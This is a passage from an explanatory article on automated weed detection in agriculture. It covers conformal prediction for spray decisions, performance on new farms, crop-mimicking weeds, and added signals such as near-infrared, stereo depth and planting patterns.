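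The 90% guarantee applies to all plants together, so a plant with a single label may have a lower chance of being labelled correctly. When crop and weed are the only classes, the set "crop or weed" can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on plants with a single label. If 20% of plants get that set and 10% of all sets are wrong, 12.5% of the single labels are wrong.

Melki and colleagues calibrated each class separately, so that the prediction sets for at least 90% of weeds would include "weed". With the simplest score, spraying whenever the set includes "weed" is the same as spraying whenever the weed confidence is above a fixed threshold, 0.30 in the example. Conformal prediction therefore gives a threshold that limits missed weeds, whereas the cost-based threshold balances missed weeds against sprayed crops.

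A laser operator would probably want the limit on crop hits instead, and could get it by treating a plant only if "crop" is not in its set. At a 10% target, the machine might still hit 6,000 of a hectare's 60,000 lettuces. A target of 0.1% would reduce that to 60 on average, but would require at least 999 calibration lettuces, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores.

### Results on familiar and new farms

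The 510,600 photographs came from 21 farms in France and other European countries, and each showed the ground under one spray nozzle. Agronomists labelled each image as corn, rapeseed, sugar beet, sunflower, weed or bare background, and used "weed" whenever a weed was visible, even beside a crop plant. The model was a ResNet-50.

In the first experiment, the training, calibration and test images all came from the same older part of the collection, where 29% of images contained weeds. Melki and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random splits between calibration and test images:

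| Spraying rule | Weed images sprayed | Sprayed images that contained weeds | All images sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weed" is in the set | 90% | 63% | 40% |
| "Weed" is the most plausible class in the set | 76% | 75% | 32% |
| "Weed" is the only class in the set | 70% | 83% | 25% |

Only the first rule comes with the guarantee. Without sets, the network recognised 82% of the weed images, and 74% of the images it labelled as weed were weeds. The second rule therefore has no clear advantage over the ordinary classifier.

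The second experiment applied the same network and cut-off to ten new farms. The share of weed images with "weed" in the set ranged from 78% to 94%, averaged 90%, and reached the target on seven farms. The new images clearly differed from the old. The network's recognition of rapeseed, for example, fell from 85% to 45%. The system therefore did well without a guarantee, although Melki and colleagues say that it maintained its guarantee on the new farms. High coverage could also lead to unnecessary spraying. On one farm the first rule caught 94% of the weeds but sprayed 69% of the images, when only 24% contained weeds.

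All of this is based on stored images, and Melki and colleagues leave a field trial to later work. The analysis assumes that spray never drifts and that the camera sees each plant once.

### Weeds that change after calibration

An attacker breaks the exchangeability condition by choosing what to put in front of the camera after the engineers have set the cut-off. If a printed pattern raised the correct-class score of every weed beside it from 0.2 to 0.8, all of those scores would exceed a cut-off of 0.70, and the sets would always omit "weed".

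Evolving weeds break the condition more slowly. Suppose that, of 1,000 weeds, 50 look so much like the crop that their sets never include "weed", and another 50 of the remaining 950 escape by chance. The machine has missed 100 weeds, which meets its 10% target. Half of these survivors are look-alikes, and if they breed true and produce as much seed as the other survivors, half of next year's weeds will be look-alikes too. With the same model and cut-off, the machine would then miss about 53% of the weeds. Seed already in the soil would slow this change.

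Engineers can respond by labelling a fresh random sample from the field and calculating a new cut-off. A sample with about 100 weeds would be enough for a 10% target and would take far less work than retraining. The new cut-off again limits errors to 10% on average, as long as the weeds stay like those in the sample, but it doesn't make the model better at telling the plants apart. To cover 90% of next year's weeds in the example, the cut-off has to rise until at least four fifths of the look-alikes count as possible weeds, which makes any crop plant with similar scores ambiguous too.

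The sample must also represent all the weeds the machine will encounter. If labellers mistake the most crop-like weeds for crop, those plants are left out of the weed calibration and the cut-off is set too low. An attacker can also change the pattern again after each recalibration. Melki and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for groups such as individual farms, but they did not test whether this would have helped the farm where coverage was 78%.

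### Spare, treat, revisit or ask

Sparing every ambiguous plant protects the crop but lets many weeds through. In the first experiment, spraying only when "weed" was the sole class missed 30% of weeds, compared with 10% when ambiguous images also triggered spraying.

Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues (2025), in *WeedsGalore*, nevertheless suggest sparing uncertain areas in some cases. They photographed maize and weeds in Germany from a drone and trained a segmentation model that repeats each prediction five times with random parts of the network switched off. Uncertainty, calculated from the averaged scores, was high where the model made mistakes. In a second maize field, the model missed many maize plants in areas overrun by weeds, and its uncertainty there was high. They write that a weeding system might leave such areas unsprayed to avoid harming the crop. This would leave the weediest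 patches untreated. The uncertainty estimates were also less reliable in the second field, where the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.2 to 8.9 percentage points.

A policy of sparing uncertain plants also helps ambiguous weeds survive, even if they wouldn't pass for the crop. With a cut-off of 0.70, a weed is spared at a crop confidence of only 0.30. If the machine kills 95% of the clear weeds and none of the ambiguous ones, an ambiguous weed is 20 times as likely to survive. Treating a random half of the ambiguous plants would reduce that advantage to tenfold, and treating 90% to about threefold, but the machine would hit more crop plants.

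Whether a robot should treat an ambiguous plant depends mostly on how much harm the treatment would do if the plant is a crop. A sprayer can treat nearly every ambiguous plant if the crop tolerates its herbicide, but a laser or hoe has to be much more selective.

The robot can photograph an ambiguous plant again a moment later, since a moving camera often captures the same plant several times from different angles. It can also come back after a week or more, when the plant has grown. Barnyardgrass is easy to tell from rice once it flowers, but by then it has competed with the crop for most of the season, and the robot has to find the same plant again and kill it before it drops its seed.

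Asking a person about every ambiguous plant would take too long. In Melki and colleagues' tests, about a fifth of the sets did not contain exactly one class. If the same were true of a hectare with 60,000 lettuces and 1,000 weeds, someone would have to judge about 12,000 photographs, which would take about 17 hours at five seconds each. A more practical approach would be to check 100 ambiguous plants at random and use the result to set the rule for the whole field. If 80 of them turn out to be weeds, a sprayer should probably treat the other ambiguous plants too. These labels could not replace a calibration sample, though, because they leave out the plants that the model assigned to a single class.

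### Near-infrared images

More evidence could leave fewer plants ambiguous. An ordinary camera records red, green and blue light. A multispectral camera also records other bands, usually near-infrared, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, and red edge, which lies between red and near-infrared.

Celikkan and colleagues trained the same networks with and without these two bands. *Lightweight Multispectral Crop-Weed Segmentation for Precision Agriculture* (Galymzhankyzy and Martinson, 2025) repeated the comparison on the same photographs with a much smaller network. *Multispectral Fine-Grained Classification of Blackgrass in Wheat and Barley Crops* (Darbyshire, Coutts and colleagues, 2025) studied a grass weed that resembles the crop, and tested its models on fields not used for training.

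| Study and measure | Without the added bands | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Celikkan and colleagues, maize, overlap averaged over soil, crop and weed | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Celikkan and colleagues, overlap for barnyardgrass only | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Galymzhankyzy and Martinson, same maize, average overlap | 63.1% | 78.9% |
| Darbyshire and colleagues, accuracy, red band plus near-infrared | 77.2% | 86.0% |
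| Darbyshire and colleagues, accuracy, red and blue bands plus near-infrared | 77.0% | 88.4% |

Overlap is the same measure as the agreement between boxes, applied to outlined regions. Much of Galymzhankyzy and Martinson's 15.8-point gain seems to come from how badly their small network did without the extra bands. Celikkan and colleagues' larger network scored 79.3% with ordinary colour alone, slightly more than the small network scored with every band. Both studies tested on about 25 images from a single field.

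The blackgrass result is the most relevant to mimicry. It suggests that near-infrared can help separate a grass weed from a cereal, even in new fields. However, neither baseline was an ordinary colour camera, which would also record green, and some combinations of bands did worse than combinations with fewer bands. Comont, by contrast, found no benefit from multispectral data in drone images of flowering blackgrass.

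Results in soybeans are mixed too. In *Soybean Field Weed Segmentation and Prescription Map Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding near-infrared to ordinary colour significantly raised average overlap, by 2.58 points, but that adding red edge as well brought no further improvement. In an earlier comparison described in *Advancements in Weed Mapping* (2025), an ordinary camera was 93.8% accurate and a multispectral one 93.4%. Li and colleagues report that the multispectral camera in that comparison found more of the broad-leaved weeds (80.2% against 75.0%), but that a smaller share of the areas it labelled as grass were actually grass (56.9% against 66.8%).

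Li and colleagues point out that common measures based on these bands mainly reflect greenness and vigour, not species. A healthy mimic beside a healthy crop plant might therefore match it in near-infrared too. Extra bands also don't solve the problem of unfamiliar conditions. In *BAWSeg* (2026), a test on multispectral images of barley, the score for the crop stayed fairly stable when conditions changed, but the score for weeds fell. *YOLOv12n-RMB*, a study of maize seedlings, used an ordinary action camera because multispectral cameras cost much more and need more calibration and data storage.

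### Height and a second viewpoint

Two cameras side by side can measure depth, because a nearby leaf shifts more between the two images than the soil below it. *Weed Classification for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Dadashzadeh, Abbaspour-Gilandeh and colleagues, 2020) cites a laboratory study in which depth and colour separated crops from weeds only when their heights differed considerably. Depth might therefore expose a flat printed pattern on the soil, but would do little to distinguish a barnyardgrass seedling from the equally tall rice around it.

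Dadashzadeh and colleagues used a stereo camera without calculating depth in an Iranian rice field where barnyardgrass was among the weeds. They measured the colour, shape and texture of each plant in both images and averaged the measurements. Accuracy was about 88% with either image alone and 92% with the average. The second view may have helped where a leaf or shadow obscured part of the plant in the first. They split the plants at random between training and testing, so the absolute figures are probably too high for a new field.

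### Learning the planting pattern

Farmers sow many crops at regular intervals, while weeds come up more or less anywhere. Lottes, Behley and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection*, trained a model to use this difference in sugar beet. Their robot photographed the row as it drove, and the model took in the current image and four earlier ones that did not overlap. One part of the network processed each image separately, and another processed all five together so it could learn the spacing of the plants. The last layers combined the outputs of both parts and labelled every pixel as soil, crop or weed.

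They compared this model with one of similar size that lacked the second part. Both used near-infrared as well as colour. The scores are F1, averaged over crop and weed:

| Test images | Appearance only | Appearance and planting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Near Stuttgart, after training near Bonn | 81.9% | 92.4% |
| Near Bonn, a year after the training images | 73.7% | 86.6% |
| Same field as the training images, with beets about six times as large | 69.3% | 92.3% |

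In the last test, the share of weeds found rose from 45.5% to 92.4%. The planting pattern stayed the same as the leaves grew, so it was still useful when the plants no longer looked like those in the training images. Using the pattern did not fully replace local labels, however. On the later images from near Bonn, an older method retrained with 100 labelled local images scored 92.8%, about six points more than the new model.

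Lottes and colleagues also ran a simulation in which every plant was a blob of the same size, so position was the only cue. The model found 99.1% of the weeds away from the crop row but only 84.2% of those within it. A weed that comes up where a beet failed to emerge is where a crop plant should be, so spacing can't reveal it. Weeds in the row are also the most harmful. Gómez, Moreno and Andújar (2025), in *Intelligent Inter- and Intra-Row Early Weed Detection in Commercial Maize Crops*, report that these weeds can reduce yields by 18% to 76% and that crop leaves hide more of them. Position helps even less in wheat, which farmers usually sow in a nearly continuous line, because it can identify only the ryegrass between the rows.

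One advantage of position over appearance is that a weed usually can't pass its position on to its offspring. Where a seed lands is mostly chance, so the offspring of a weed that survived in the row are not much more likely to grow there. The exception is weed seed mixed with the crop seed, such as the flat vetch seeds that passed for lentils, which a seed drill would place in the row along with the crop.

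*Three-Dimensional Crop Phenotyping for Crop Protection*, a 2026 review, describes a mechanical weeder that combines position with depth. The weeder identifies most plants correctly but is still a prototype.

### What a mimic would have to match

A second signal is most useful when it does not depend on the same features as the first. A colour image might rate a seedling as equally likely to be wheat or ryegrass. If its near-infrared reading is four times as common in ryegrass as in wheat, and its height three times as common, the odds of ryegrass become 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. A machine with a threshold of 0.9 would treat it. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two readings are independent within each species. If taller plants simply reflect more near-infrared, height adds nothing. The odds then stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and the machine spares the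 plant.

The same reasoning applies to weeds that evolve to resemble crops. If 1% of ryegrass plants pass as wheat in colour and 1% pass in near-infrared, only 1 in 10,000 would pass both tests if the traits were unrelated. If half of the plants that pass the first test also pass the second, perhaps because both depend on leaf thickness, the figure is 1 in 200. A mimic may also match wheat on each measurement but not on the combination. For example, a ryegrass plant might be as tall as the oldest wheat in the field but have leaves as narrow as the youngest, which no wheat plant does. Two separate checks would pass it, but a model that uses both measurements together could recognise it as a mimic.

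Combining signals can also weaken the conformal guarantee. If engineers calibrate a colour model and a near-infrared model separately at 90% and keep only the classes that appear in both sets, fewer plants will be ambiguous. But each set can omit the correct class 10% of the time, so at least one of them may omit it up to 20% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 80%. To keep the 90% guarantee, engineers could calibrate each model at 95%, or combine the signals in one model and calibrate that at 90%.

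Once machines use near-infrared, selection will also favour weeds that match the crop in that band. How quickly weeds could come to match the crop in both colour and near-infrared images depends on whether the same genes affect both. Researchers could test this in ryegrass by photographing Coleman's selected plants and their unselected ancestors in near-infrared. If two generations of selection by an ordinary colour camera had also made the plants more wheat-like in near-infrared, the extra band would offer less protection than expected from its accuracy on today's weeds.
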